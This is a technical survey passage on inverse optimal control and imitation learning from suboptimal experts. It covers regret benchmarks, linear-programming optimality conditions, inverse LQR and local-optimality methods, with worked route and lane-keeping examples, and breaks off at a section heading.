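# Inverse optimal control and imitation learning from suboptimal experts with regret-based objectives

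## Background on costs, demonstrations and regret

Inverse optimal control uses recordings of someone's behaviour, called demonstrations, to infer the cost they are minimising. A cost function assigns a number to each situation and action, and lower is better. Imitation learning uses demonstrations to produce a policy, which is a rule for acting that a learner, usually a machine, can follow in the expert's place. An expert is any person or system whose demonstrations the learner sees, including one that performs the task badly. Flawed experts cause much of the difficulty in this subject, and one family of remedies chooses the cost or the policy by its regret, which is how much more a choice costs than a stated benchmark.

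People use demonstrations because costs are hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Both men could drive competently, but neither believed he could state the exact weights, which is much harder than showing someone how to drive. They report that in practice engineers often adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right.

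### Where the subject came from

In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked when a linear controller, whose correction is a linear function of the system's state, minimises some quadratic cost. Machine learning researchers later took up the question under the name inverse reinforcement learning. (Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward, which is a cost with the sign flipped.) Stuart Russell proposed the idea informally in 1998, according to *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025). In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal, found that it was large, and used linear programming to choose one. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng instead sought a policy that performs about as well as the expert, accepting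 that they might never learn the expert's true reward.

Operations researchers were meanwhile building a parallel field, inverse optimisation, with little reference to this work. The aim is to find the objective, or the constraints, that would make an observed decision optimal. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, trace the field to work such as Burton and Toint (1992), who estimated the costs of road segments from shortest-path choices, and Ahuja and Orlin (2001), who showed that the inverse of a linear programme can itself be a linear programme. Early methods required a perfect fit between objective and decision. Newer "data-driven" methods allow noisy or inconsistent decisions and penalise the misfit. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (2026) extends this to finding objectives whose solutions beat the agent's own suboptimal actions.

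Economists have a third version, structural estimation of dynamic choices, which Rawat and Rust (2026) compare with the machine learning version in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Economists explain erratic choices by random shocks to each option's payoff that only the agent can see. One popular approach to inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes the agent gets a bonus for behaving randomly. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that both assumptions produce exactly the same choice probabilities when the scales of the shocks and the bonus are suitably matched, so observed behaviour cannot distinguish them. The methods also work at scale. Rawat and Rust cite a Google Maps study that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

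### The forward problem

In the forward problem, the cost is known and the goal is to find the best policy. The standard setting is the Markov decision process, a model of acting over time. At each step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$ (such as the driver's position), and the agent takes an action $a_t$ (such as a turn) and incurs a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$. The world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s_t,a_t)$, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

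Costs that fall later count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies them once for every step of delay, so that at $\gamma=0.9$ a cost ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of the same cost today. The value function is the total discounted cost that a policy will run up from a given state:

$$V^{\pi}_c(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

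The Q-function is the cost of taking one particular action now plus the future cost that follows from it. For an agent who acts optimally from the next step onwards,

$$Q^*_c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*_c(s'),\qquad V^*_c(s)=\min_a Q^*_c(s,a).$$

The second equation is the Bellman equation, and it implies that a policy is optimal if it takes the action with the lowest $Q^*_c(s,a)$ in each state. The gap $Q^*_c(s,a)-V^*_c(s)$ is the extra cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, compared with acting optimally from the start.

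One can solve these equations by starting with any guess for $V^*_c$, computing the right-hand side, and feeding the result back in. Each pass shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$, which guarantees a unique solution but makes progress slow when $\gamma$ is near 1. Rawat and Rust point out that each pass also takes a number of operations that grows with the square of the number of states, and a grid over several continuous variables has many states. This computation adds up because many inverse methods solve the forward problem again for each candidate cost. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) shows that in the worst case, when the learner has to explore an unfamiliar environment by trial, this standard loop needs a number of interactions exponential in the length of the task.

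### A menu of three routes

A much smaller problem is enough to illustrate most of the ideas. A driver has three routes to work, each with two features, the minutes it takes and a hazard score. The driver's cost is $w$ times the minutes plus $(1-w)$ times the hazard score, where $w$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the driver cares about time.

| Route | Minutes | Hazard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
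| A | 1 | 6 | $6-5w$ |
| B | 3 | 3 | $3$ |
| C | 6 | 1 | $1+5w$ |

Route A is fast and dangerous, C is slow and safe, and B costs 3 however the driver weighs speed against safety. There is only one state and nothing happens after the choice, so each route's cost is also its Q-value. The forward problem is trivial. At $w=0.8$, routes A, B and C cost 2, 3 and 5, so the driver should take A. In the inverse problem, an observer sees the driver take B and wants to infer $w$. If the driver chose optimally, $w$ must lie in a middle range, but the choice of B doesn't determine its exact value.

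### Occupancy measures and convexity

Over many steps, the useful way to describe a policy is by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries add up to 1. If a policy takes one action at the start and then repeats another action in a second state for ever, then at $\gamma=0.9$ the first pair has occupancy 0.1 and the second 0.9. A policy's total cost, scaled by the same factor, is then a weighted sum,

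$$\rho_c(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)=\langle\mu_\pi,c\rangle,$$

which is linear in the occupancy measure and also linear in the cost. On the route menu the occupancy measure is just the probability of each route. A driver who tosses a coin between A and C pays $\tfrac12(6-5w)+\tfrac12(1+5w)=3.5$ on average, at every $w$.

Linearity pays off because of convexity. A set is convex when it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and a function $f$ is convex when its graph never rises above the chord between two of its points:

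$$f(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)y)\le\lambda f(x)+(1-\lambda)f(y)\quad\text{for }0\le\lambda\le1.$$

Minimising a convex function over a convex set is a convex problem. Every local minimum is global, so a standard solver that finds somewhere it cannot improve has found the answer. Occupancy measures form such a set. Junca and Leiva use the classical result that a non-negative $\mu$ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it balances at every state,

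$$\sum_a\mu(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\nu_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a),$$

where $\nu_0$ is the distribution of starting states. In words, the time spent in a state equals the time that begins there plus the discounted time that flows in. These are linear constraints, so the forward problem becomes a linear programme: minimise $\langle\mu,c\rangle$ subject to balance. Dividing $\mu(s,a)$ by the total for its state gives back the policy. The same linearity will later make certain losses convex in the cost.

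### Three things a learner might want

In the inverse problem, the cost is unknown. The observer has the states, the actions, often a model of how states change, and either the expert's policy $\pi_E$ or a sample of its behaviour. The observer should compute a cost function, a rule for single actions, or a whole policy, depending on how the result will be used.

A cost function is the right output for someone who wants to explain the expert or predict behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Danish car taxes, which had been among the world's highest for so long that past data held almost no variation to learn from. Gillingham and colleagues estimated buyers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how the same buyers would behave under other rates. Copying past purchases, however faithfully, could not have produced those predictions. However, the observer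 must choose one cost function from the many that fit, and must still solve a forward problem to turn it into behaviour.

A rule for single actions needs only the present state as input, and one can evaluate each action separately with a Q-function, which already includes the future cost. Much of inverse optimisation uses data of this kind, where an agent faces a new problem each time and the observer records the response. However, Swamy and colleagues doubt that methods based on Q-functions would recover consistent rewards from agents in different environments, because a Q-function depends on the dynamics of the environment.

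With a whole policy, the learner answers for everything its actions lead to, and the test is the total cost $\rho_c(\pi)$. Surprisingly, this can be easier than naming the cost. Suppose the cost is a weighted sum of known features with weight vector $w$, and let $f(\pi)$ be the vector of discounted feature totals that policy $\pi$ runs up. Abbeel and Ng's argument is then one line:

$$|w\cdot f(\pi)-w\cdot f(\pi_E)|\le\|w\|\,\|f(\pi)-f(\pi_E)\|.$$

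If the learner's feature totals come within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, its cost is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's for every weight vector of length at most 1, so the true weights need not be known. On the route menu, the driver decides only once, so a rule for single actions is the same as a whole policy. They differ once each turn determines the next junction.

### Copying the expert's actions

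The obvious alternative to all three is to skip costs altogether and copy. Behavioural cloning treats the demonstrations as labelled examples, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the label, and trains a policy to predict the label. In its simplest form, for $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each and a policy that names one action per state, it minimises the share of wrong predictions:

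$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{nH}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\{\pi(s^i_h)\neq a^i_h\}.$$

The formula contains no cost, so every wrong prediction counts the same, whether it is harmless or ruinous. Swamy and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that moves along a grid of three rows. The agent earns reward for staying in the top two rows, and the expert always keeps to the centre row. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step slips down with probability $p$, and its later policies go straight. If the learner copies the expert's first move perfectly, it goes straight and, over $T$ steps, falls short of the expert by $p(T-1)$ on average. Moving up first would differ from the expert's move but lose nothing, because a slip would then land in the centre row.

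In the standard analysis of cloning, the bound on performance loss grows with the square of the task's length, because small errors carry the learner into states the expert never visited, where it errs more. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to what the expert did. It proves that performance loss then grows only linearly with length for a deterministic expert and one policy shared across all steps. For experts who randomise, quadratic growth can be unavoidable. In the paper's experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to be comparable across lengths, longer tasks did not hurt the clone.

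When the expert is flawed, the more serious objection to cloning is that even a perfect clone reproduces the expert's flaws. For example, a perfect clone of a bad driver also drives badly. Whether that counts as success depends on what the clone is compared with.

### Two benchmarks for regret

Take the driver with $w=0.8$ again and suppose that the expert drove route B. The learner takes C, which costs $1+5\times0.8=5$. Against the expert, who paid 3, the learner's regret is $5-3=2$. Against the best possible choice, route A at a cost of 2, it is $5-2=3$. In general the two quantities are

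$$\rho_c(\pi)-\rho_c(\pi_E)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\rho_c(\pi)-\min_{\pi'}\rho_c(\pi').$$

Regret against the expert can be negative, unlike regret against the best possible choice. A learner that chose A, for example, would have a regret of $-1$ against the expert. A clone that chose B would have no regret against the expert but a regret of 1 against the best choice, the same as the expert's.

Both benchmarks are in regular use, and both are often called simply "regret". Foster and colleagues measure the learner against the expert, and stress that the expert may be any policy, optimal or not. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also compares the learner with the expert. Inverse optimisation more often evaluates the expert's own choice. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (2015) introduced the suboptimality loss, which is the regret of the observed choice against the best possible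 one under a candidate cost.

When the cost is known, both regrets rank learners identically, because they differ only by the expert's shortfall, which is the same for every learner. When the cost is unknown, the shortfall varies across candidate costs, and the ranking can reverse. Suppose the learner knows only that $w$ is at least 0.5, must choose a single route, and wants to minimize its worst-case regret, the largest regret over all the values of $w$ still possible. If regret is measured against an expert who takes route B, the worst case is 0 for B and 0.5 for A, reached at $w=0.5$, so the learner should copy the expert. If regret is measured against the best possible choice, the worst case is still 0.5 for A but rises to 2 for B, reached at $w=1$, where A costs 1 and B costs 3, so the learner should take A. The results in later sections depend on the benchmark in the same way.

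## Recovering a cost from an optimal expert

The inverse problem is easiest when the expert makes no mistakes and the observer knows both the expert's policy and how actions change the state, so only the cost is unknown. Even then, many costs usually fit the policy, but a list of linear conditions describes all of them exactly.

### Optimality as linear conditions

As a linear programme, the forward problem minimises $\langle\mu,c\rangle$ over occupancy measures $\mu$. Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme built from the same numbers, and here the two have the same optimal value. The dual has one variable $v(s)$ for each state:

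$$\max_{v}\ (1-\gamma)\sum_s\nu_0(s)\,v(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(s)\le c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\ \text{ for all }s,a.$$

The constraint keeps $v(s)$ no higher than the cost of taking any action now and incurring $v$ from the next state onwards. Any such $v$ is a lower bound on the cost of every policy, and the highest one is the optimal value function.

A standard rule called complementary slackness links the two programmes. As Junca and Leiva apply it, an expert with occupancy measure $\mu_E$ is optimal under the cost $c$ exactly when some $v$ satisfies

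$$\delta(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')-v(s)\ \ge 0\quad\text{for all }s,a,$$

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu_E(s,a)\,\delta(s,a)=0.$$

The quantity $\delta(s,a)$ is the slack of action $a$ in state $s$. The first condition means that no action in any state, including actions the expert never takes, can achieve a lower cost than $v$. In the second condition, neither factor can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every action the expert takes has zero slack and therefore achieves the lowest cost $v$ allows. When $v$ is the optimal value function, the slack equals $Q^*_c(s,a)-V^*_c(s)$, the extra cost of taking $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards.

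The proof is short. Multiply each slack by the occupancy measure of any policy $\pi$ and add up. The balance equations cancel $v$ everywhere except at the start, which leaves

$$\rho_c(\pi)\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\sum_s\nu_0(s)\,v(s).$$

The second condition makes this an equality for the expert, so no policy has a lower cost than the expert's. Conversely, if the expert is optimal, then $v=V^*_c$ satisfies both conditions.

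In these conditions, $\mu_E$ and $P$ are data and the unknowns $c$ and $v$ never multiply each other, so the set of feasible costs is convex. The value function is another unknown in the same programme, so the observer doesn't have to solve a forward problem for each candidate cost. The observer writes an inequality for each state-action pair and one equality for the expert, adds whatever else is known about the cost, and minimises some criterion over the solutions. Junca and Leiva, for example, look for a cost close to a prior guess.

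The route menu has a single state, so $v$ is one number. The expert took B, so B must have zero slack, which gives $v=3$. The other two inequalities, $6-5w\ge3$ and $1+5w\ge3$, give $0.4\le w\le0.6$.

Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, prove the same equivalence for continuous states and actions. They assume that both range over closed and bounded sets and that costs and transition probabilities change at a limited rate. The expert may randomise or react to the whole history, because the equivalence depends on the expert's policy only through its occupancy measure. Since the programme now has infinitely many unknowns and inequalities, they restrict $c$ and $v$ to combinations of chosen basis functions and impose the inequalities only at randomly sampled state-action pairs. They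 also give bounds on how many samples suffice.

### What perfect data leave open

Some costs that satisfy these conditions are useless. Any constant cost $C$, including zero, satisfies them with $v=C/(1-\gamma)$, because it makes every policy optimal. Multiplying $c$ and $v$ by the same positive number also preserves both conditions. Kamoutsi and colleagues show that the feasible costs form a closed convex cone, so the sum of two feasible costs is also feasible.

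A less obvious freedom is potential shaping. Pick any function $\varphi$ of the state and change the cost to

$$c'(s,a)=c(s,a)+\varphi(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\varphi(s').$$

Along a path, the added terms are on average $\varphi(s_0)-\gamma\varphi(s_1)$, then $\gamma\varphi(s_1)-\gamma^2\varphi(s_2)$, and so on. Everything cancels except $\varphi(s_0)$, which does not depend on the policy. Every policy's total cost therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. In the linear conditions, replacing $v$ by $v+\varphi$ leaves every slack unchanged.

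A learner who only needs to act as the expert did can ignore this ambiguity until the menu or the dynamics change. Suppose route B closes. For a driver with $w=0.4$, A has a cost of 4 and C has a cost of 3, so the driver should take C. For a driver with $w=0.6$, the two costs are reversed, so the driver should take A. Both drivers took B before the closure, so we could not distinguish them from any number of trips recorded on the old menu.

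Shaping causes a similar problem when the dynamics change. Suppose a driver at a junction can turn left into a quiet street at no cost, or right onto a ring road at a cost of 1, with no costs afterwards. The driver turns left. Let $\gamma=0.9$ and set $\varphi$ to 10 on the ring road and 0 elsewhere. The shaped cost is $-8$ for turning right and 1 for each later step on the ring road. The later steps cost 9 in total after discounting, so turning right still costs 1 overall and left is still best. If engineers rebuild the right turn so that it also leads into the quiet street, the original cost of turning right is still 1 but the shaped cost is $-8$. A learner planning with the shaped cost would turn right and incur a regret of 1 under the original cost.

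Normalisation removes the trivial answers. For finite problems, the rule that Kamoutsi and colleagues use amounts to

$$\sum_{s,a}\delta(s,a)=1.$$

Since no slack is negative, at least one action somewhere must be strictly worse than the best. This rules out a constant cost, which makes all actions equally good. The rule also fixes the scale, because doubling the cost doubles the sum. However, it can't remove shaping, because shaping leaves the slacks unchanged, and it doesn't choose between costs that differ in substance. On the route menu, the slacks of A, B and C are $3-5w$, $0$ and $5w-2$. They add up to 1 at every $w$, so the rule still allows every $w$ from 0.4 to 0.6.

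The observer needs more than the expert's choices to narrow the set further. Restricting what the cost may depend on is often the most effective step. For instance, if a driver's cost must be a combination of travel time and hazard, few shaping terms will have that form.

### Linear dynamics and quadratic costs

Control engineers often had a controller that worked and wanted to know whether it was also optimal for some cost. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, gave a complete answer to this inverse problem for a linear system with one control input, constant coefficients, measurable states and a quadratic cost.

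A system with one state variable is enough to show the method. Let $x$ be an error, such as a car's distance from the middle of its lane, and let $u$ be the correction, so that the next error is $x'=x+u$. Each step costs $qx^2+ru^2$, with $q$ the price of error and $r$ the price of effort, and there is no discounting. The value function then has the form $px^2$. The expert chooses $u$ to minimise $ru^2+p(x+u)^2$, which gives

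$$u=-Kx,\qquad K=\frac{p}{r+p}.$$

The number $K$ is the gain, the fraction of the error that the expert corrects in one step. The Bellman equation adds a second condition,

$$p=q+rK^2+p(1-K)^2.$$

The observer knows $K$ and wants $q$ and $r$. The first condition gives $p=rK/(1-K)$, and substituting this into the second gives $q=pK$, so

$$\frac{q}{r}=\frac{K^2}{1-K}.$$

An expert who corrects half the error at each step has $K=0.5$ and therefore $q/r=0.5$. The observer can recover only this ratio, not the scale of $q$ and $r$. The ratio is very sensitive to $K$ near $K=1$. It rises from 8.1 at $K=0.9$ to 18.05 at $K=0.95$, so a small error in measuring a high gain can more than double the estimated ratio.

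The controlled system follows $x'=(1-K)x$, so the state shrinks to zero for any gain $K$ between 0 and 2. But for gains between 1 and 2 the formula gives a negative $q/r$, so no cost with $q\ge0$ and $r>0$ makes them optimal. These gains overshoot zero, which takes more effort than necessary. From $x=1$, a gain of 1.5 moves the state to $-0.5$, while a gain of 0.5 moves it to $0.5$. Both positions have the same future cost, but reaching the first takes a squared effort of 2.25 and reaching the second takes 0.25. An observer who measures $K=1.5$ must give up either this form of cost or the assumption that the expert is optimal.

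This example does not have the same difficulty in continuous time. With $\dot x=u$, the optimal gain is $\sqrt{q/r}$, so every positive gain is optimal for some cost. *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems* discusses such differences between continuous and discrete time and gives an optimality criterion for systems with one input.

With several state variables, the dynamics are $x'=Ax+Bu$, the cost is $x^\top Qx+u^\top Ru$, and the value function is $x^\top Px$. The two scalar conditions become

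$$(R+B^\top PB)K=B^\top PA,\qquad P=Q+K^\top RK+(A-BK)^\top P(A-BK).$$

The first equation means that the expert's action minimises the cost of the current step plus future costs, and the second is the Bellman equation. When $A$, $B$ and $K$ are known, both are linear in $P$, $Q$ and $R$. In addition, $Q$ must have no negative eigenvalues, and $P$ and $R$ must have only positive ones. These constraints are convex, and together with the linear equations they form a semidefinite programme, the matrix counterpart of a linear programme, which standard solvers can handle. The observer estimates $K$ by regressing the expert's actions on the states, fixes $R$ to set the scale, and solves for $P$ and $Q$.

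The recovered cost is rarely unique. With three state variables and one input, the gain contains three numbers and the symmetric matrix $Q$ contains six. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) derives the exact conditions under which $Q$ is not identifiable, and accepts any $Q$ that produces the right gain, since the gain is enough to predict the agent. This is reasonable as long as $A$ and $B$ stay the same. In *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning*, Cai, Hong and colleagues (2019) learn the policy and the cost together and add a strongly convex penalty on the cost matrices, which makes the recovered cost unique but also influences which cost they recover.

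A fixed end time provides more information about the cost, because the optimal gain changes as the end approaches and each new gain adds an equation for the same cost. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) proves that, with $n$ state variables and a horizon of at least $n+2$ steps, the sequence of closed-loop matrices $A-BK_t$ determines $Q$ uniquely. For continuous time, *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) gives a matrix inequality that holds exactly when some quadratic cost fits, and a formula for all such costs. Earlier work usually assumed that the weight on control effort was known. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and gives the necessary and sufficient condition for recovering the weight uniquely from the full history of gains.

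### Convex methods for unknown dynamics

All of these results except the joint learning of Cai and colleagues assume known dynamics. If $A$ and $B$ are also unknown, the optimality conditions contain products of unknowns such as $B^\top PA$, and the problem as written is no longer convex. Two recent methods restore convexity by treating these products as the unknowns. The methods use different data, which determines how much each can recover.

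Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, work in discrete time and let the learner experiment on its own system. For any matrix $P$ and next state $x'$, the quantity $x'^\top Px'$ is a quadratic function of the current state and input, with coefficients $A^\top PA$, $A^\top PB$ and $B^\top PB$. The dynamics enter the optimality conditions only through these coefficients, so the learner can fit them to recorded transitions without estimating $A$ and $B$. Nguyen and Dao prove that the fit is exact if the data contain no noise and the inputs vary enough. With three states and one input, this takes more than ten transitions. The inverse problem then becomes a single semidefinite programme for finding the optimal controller closest to the expert's estimated gain.

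Nguyen and Dao also consider a learner whose machine differs from the expert's, perhaps because it is older. The learner's controller must make its machine move exactly as the expert's did. If the difference acts through the same channel as the control input, some gain will cancel it, but that gain may not be optimal for any standard cost. Nguyen and Dao demonstrate this with a two-state system whose controller does not use the only coordinate that the input affects directly. They solve the problem by adding a cross term between state and input to the cost. In the scalar example, the overshooting gain of 1.5 is optimal for the cost $4.5x^2+4xu+u^2$, which is positive unless $x$ and $u$ are both zero.

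Nguyen and Dao prove that, with a cross term, every stabilising gain is optimal for some cost. Their proof allows any positive $R$ and any rate of decrease in the value function, but not all of these choices work. In the scalar case with $K=1.5$, the cost can become negative unless $p\le3r$. A suitable choice always exists, so the result stands. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) had already proved that any stabilising gain is optimal for some positive quadratic cost. It also warns that the matching procedure can return a valid cost for a gain that does not stabilise the system, in which case that cost has a different optimal controller. Solving the forward problem for the recovered cost and comparing its optimal gain with the original one detects this error. With costs this flexible, knowing that the expert is optimal tells the observer only that the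 expert keeps the system stable.

Nguyen and Dao tested their methods on a simulated power system with three states. When the learner's machine differed from the expert's, the version with the cross term reproduced the expert's closed-loop matrix to within $3.8\times10^{-7}$, while an earlier iterative method had an error of 3.4. When the two machines were identical and the gain estimate was exact, Nguyen and Dao's methods had errors of $10^{-6}$ or less, against 0.74 for the iterative method. With an estimate that was off by 0.5, they report an error of only $1.7\times10^{-5}$ for the version that does not need the dynamics. That programme's only information about the expert is the faulty estimate, so the figure probably measures the distance from the estimate rather than from the expert's true gain.

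Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence*, use less data. They work in continuous time and assume that a single observed trajectory of an optimal expert is varied enough to identify $K$. They replace $A^\top P$ with a new variable $Z$, and $P$ times the closed-loop matrix with a new variable $G$. This makes every equation linear in $Z$, $G$, $P$, $Q$ and $R$. They then recover $A=P^{-1}Z^\top$ and $B=P^{-1}K^\top R$. They prove that the convex problem has the same solutions as the original one, and that their algorithm converges at a rate of $1/k$ in the number of iterations $k$. In their simulations it converged about ten times faster than a gradient-based method for the same task.

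However, many combinations of dynamics and cost produce the same trajectory, and Yu and colleagues aim to find only one of them. The possible costs can differ by much more than a scale factor. Take an expert with one state variable, dynamics $\dot x=ax+bu$ and gain $K=1$, whose error decays as $e^{-t}$. Its behavior is consistent with $a=0$, $b=1$ and $q/r=1$, but also with $a=-0.5$, $b=0.5$ and $q/r=3$. The states and actions are identical in both cases, but the second cost weights error three times as heavily relative to effort. The observer can recover only $a-bK$ and $K$ from the trajectory, and so cannot separate the system's own tendency to settle from the effect of the control.

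In Nguyen and Dao's setting, the learner's experiments remove this ambiguity because inputs that do not follow the expert's rule isolate the control's effect. A deadline can also help, because $a-bK(t)$ at two different gains gives two equations for $a$ and $b$. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) develops a theory of when one can recover both the dynamics and the cost from such data.

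### Nonlinear and noisy systems

Outside the linear case, the value function has no simple formula, but the conditions from the linear programme still apply. In *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025) build an estimator directly from these conditions. They assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities, that the cost is a weighted sum of known features, and that the expert follows a fixed, deterministic, optimal policy. The starting states must also cover the whole state space.

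The estimator finds feature weights and a value function that minimise the average slack over the recorded state-action pairs. The slack must be non-negative everywhere, and its integral over all states and actions must be at least 1, which rules out constant costs. For an optimal expert, the minimum is zero. Wang and colleagues prove that finite recordings are enough, even though the expert plans over an infinite future, because only the set of states the expert visits matters, not how often it visits them.

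The method represents the slack and the value function as polynomials to make the problem finite. Checking that a polynomial is non-negative is hard in general, but a sum of squares is never negative, and searching for a suitable one is a semidefinite programme. The estimator is therefore convex, which helps with speed and also prevents the solver from getting stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. This matters because guarantees of this kind usually hold only at the global minimum.

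The main theorem is a consistency result, which shows that the average slack under the estimated cost goes to zero as the degree of the polynomials and then the number of demonstrations go to infinity. The demonstrations therefore become optimal under the estimate, but the estimate converges to the true cost only if no other cost fits. Wang and colleagues point out that always choosing $a=0$ is optimal under both $a^2$ and $a^4$, so no amount of data from such an expert could distinguish the two costs. But if each unit of action also earned a benefit of 1, the best action would be 0.5 under the first cost and about 0.63 under the second.

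In their experiment on balancing an inverted pendulum, controllers derived from the estimated cost handled unfamiliar states and errors in the dynamics model better than behavioural cloning did. A cost can be useful even if it is only one of many possible fits, provided its features describe the task well.

### Learning the value function first

Another approach is to estimate the value function from the expert's behaviour and then read the cost off it. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, do this for a special class of problems. In these problems the agent doesn't choose from a list of actions. It chooses the probabilities of the next state directly, and pays a cost $\ell(s)$ for being in a state plus a penalty for departing from the passive dynamics $p(s'\mid s)$, which describe what would happen without control. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler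 divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With no discounting, the optimal policy has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(s'\mid s)=\frac{p(s'\mid s)\,e^{-v(s')}}{\sum_{y}p(y\mid s)\,e^{-v(y)}}.$$

The expert therefore moves towards states with a low future cost $v$, to a degree that reveals how much lower it is. If the passive dynamics lead to two states with equal probability and the expert reaches the first 80% of the time, the odds have changed from 1 to 4, and $v$ must be lower in the first state by $\ln 4\approx1.39$. Fitting $v$ to all the observed transitions by maximum likelihood is a convex problem. The cost then follows from the Bellman equation without any search:

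$$\ell(s)=v(s)+\log\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s)\,e^{-v(s')}.$$

Dvijotham and Todorov stress that the policy determines the cost uniquely here. Their modelling assumptions remove the ambiguity described above. The control penalty has a fixed weight, which sets the scale of the cost. The unknown cost depends only on the current state, which rules out shaping terms that involve the next state. Under a zero cost, the agent would follow the passive dynamics, so a zero cost can't explain an expert who departs from them. If the real expert's control penalty has a different form, the method still returns a single cost, but there is no reason to trust it.

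The class of problems is also restricted. The key condition in Dvijotham and Todorov's *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (2012) is that noise and control act in the same subspace, meaning that the agent can push the system only in directions in which noise also pushes it. In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) object on more practical grounds that large problems require building $v$ from basis functions, and good ones are hard to design and don't carry over from one domain to another. It is usually much easier to say which features a driver might care about than to guess the shape of the driver's total future cost.

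### Using only local optimality

Levine and Koltun's own method avoids both the value function and the forward problem by looking only at the neighbourhood of each demonstration. They assume that an expert chooses a sequence of actions with probability proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is the total reward along the path, or minus the total cost. Computing that probability exactly would require a comparison with every other possible sequence. Levine and Koltun instead approximate $R$ near the demonstration by a quadratic function, with gradient $g$ and matrix of second derivatives $H$ with respect to the actions. For $d$ action variables, the log-likelihood becomes

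$$\tfrac12\,g^\top H^{-1}g+\tfrac12\log|{-H}|-\tfrac d2\log2\pi.$$

Near a peak of the reward, $H$ is negative definite, so the first term is at most zero and reaches zero when the gradient vanishes. The term therefore favours rewards under which no small change to the expert's actions would have helped. The second term favours a steep peak, where small changes would have lowered the reward sharply. It also excludes the zero reward, which has no peak.

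When the reward is a weighted sum of features, $g$ and $H$ are linear in the weights, and maximising this expression is a convex problem over the weights that put the demonstration near a peak. A starting point is hard to find because the logarithm is undefined if the demonstration lies in a valley. Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature that guarantees a peak, then gradually reduce that feature's weight to zero. If the dynamics are linearised around the demonstration, computing time grows only in proportion to the length of the path.

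This method makes a weaker assumption about the expert than any of the others, because the demonstrations need to be only locally optimal. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route to the destination. The local method can still learn from the turns. However, a better route exists under the driver's true cost, so the conditions from the linear programme fail, and a method that requires global optimality has to distort the cost to make the chosen route appear optimal.

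Wang and colleagues object that methods based on first-order optimality rely on local conditions. If the demonstration is only locally optimal under the recovered cost, a controller that minimises this cost globally may behave quite differently, with no guarantee on its performance. The objection is strongest when the learner plans over a wider range of choices than the demonstrations cover. For example, a cost learned from well-executed turns should work well for steering and braking, but the demonstrations give little reason to trust it for choosing between whole routes.

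## What goes wrong when the expert errs or has a wrong value function

An observer who assumes that the expert is optimal will interpret the expert's mistakes as preferences. The inferred cost function can therefore be wrong even if it fits the demonstrations perfectly.

### A wrong value function in the lane-keeping problem

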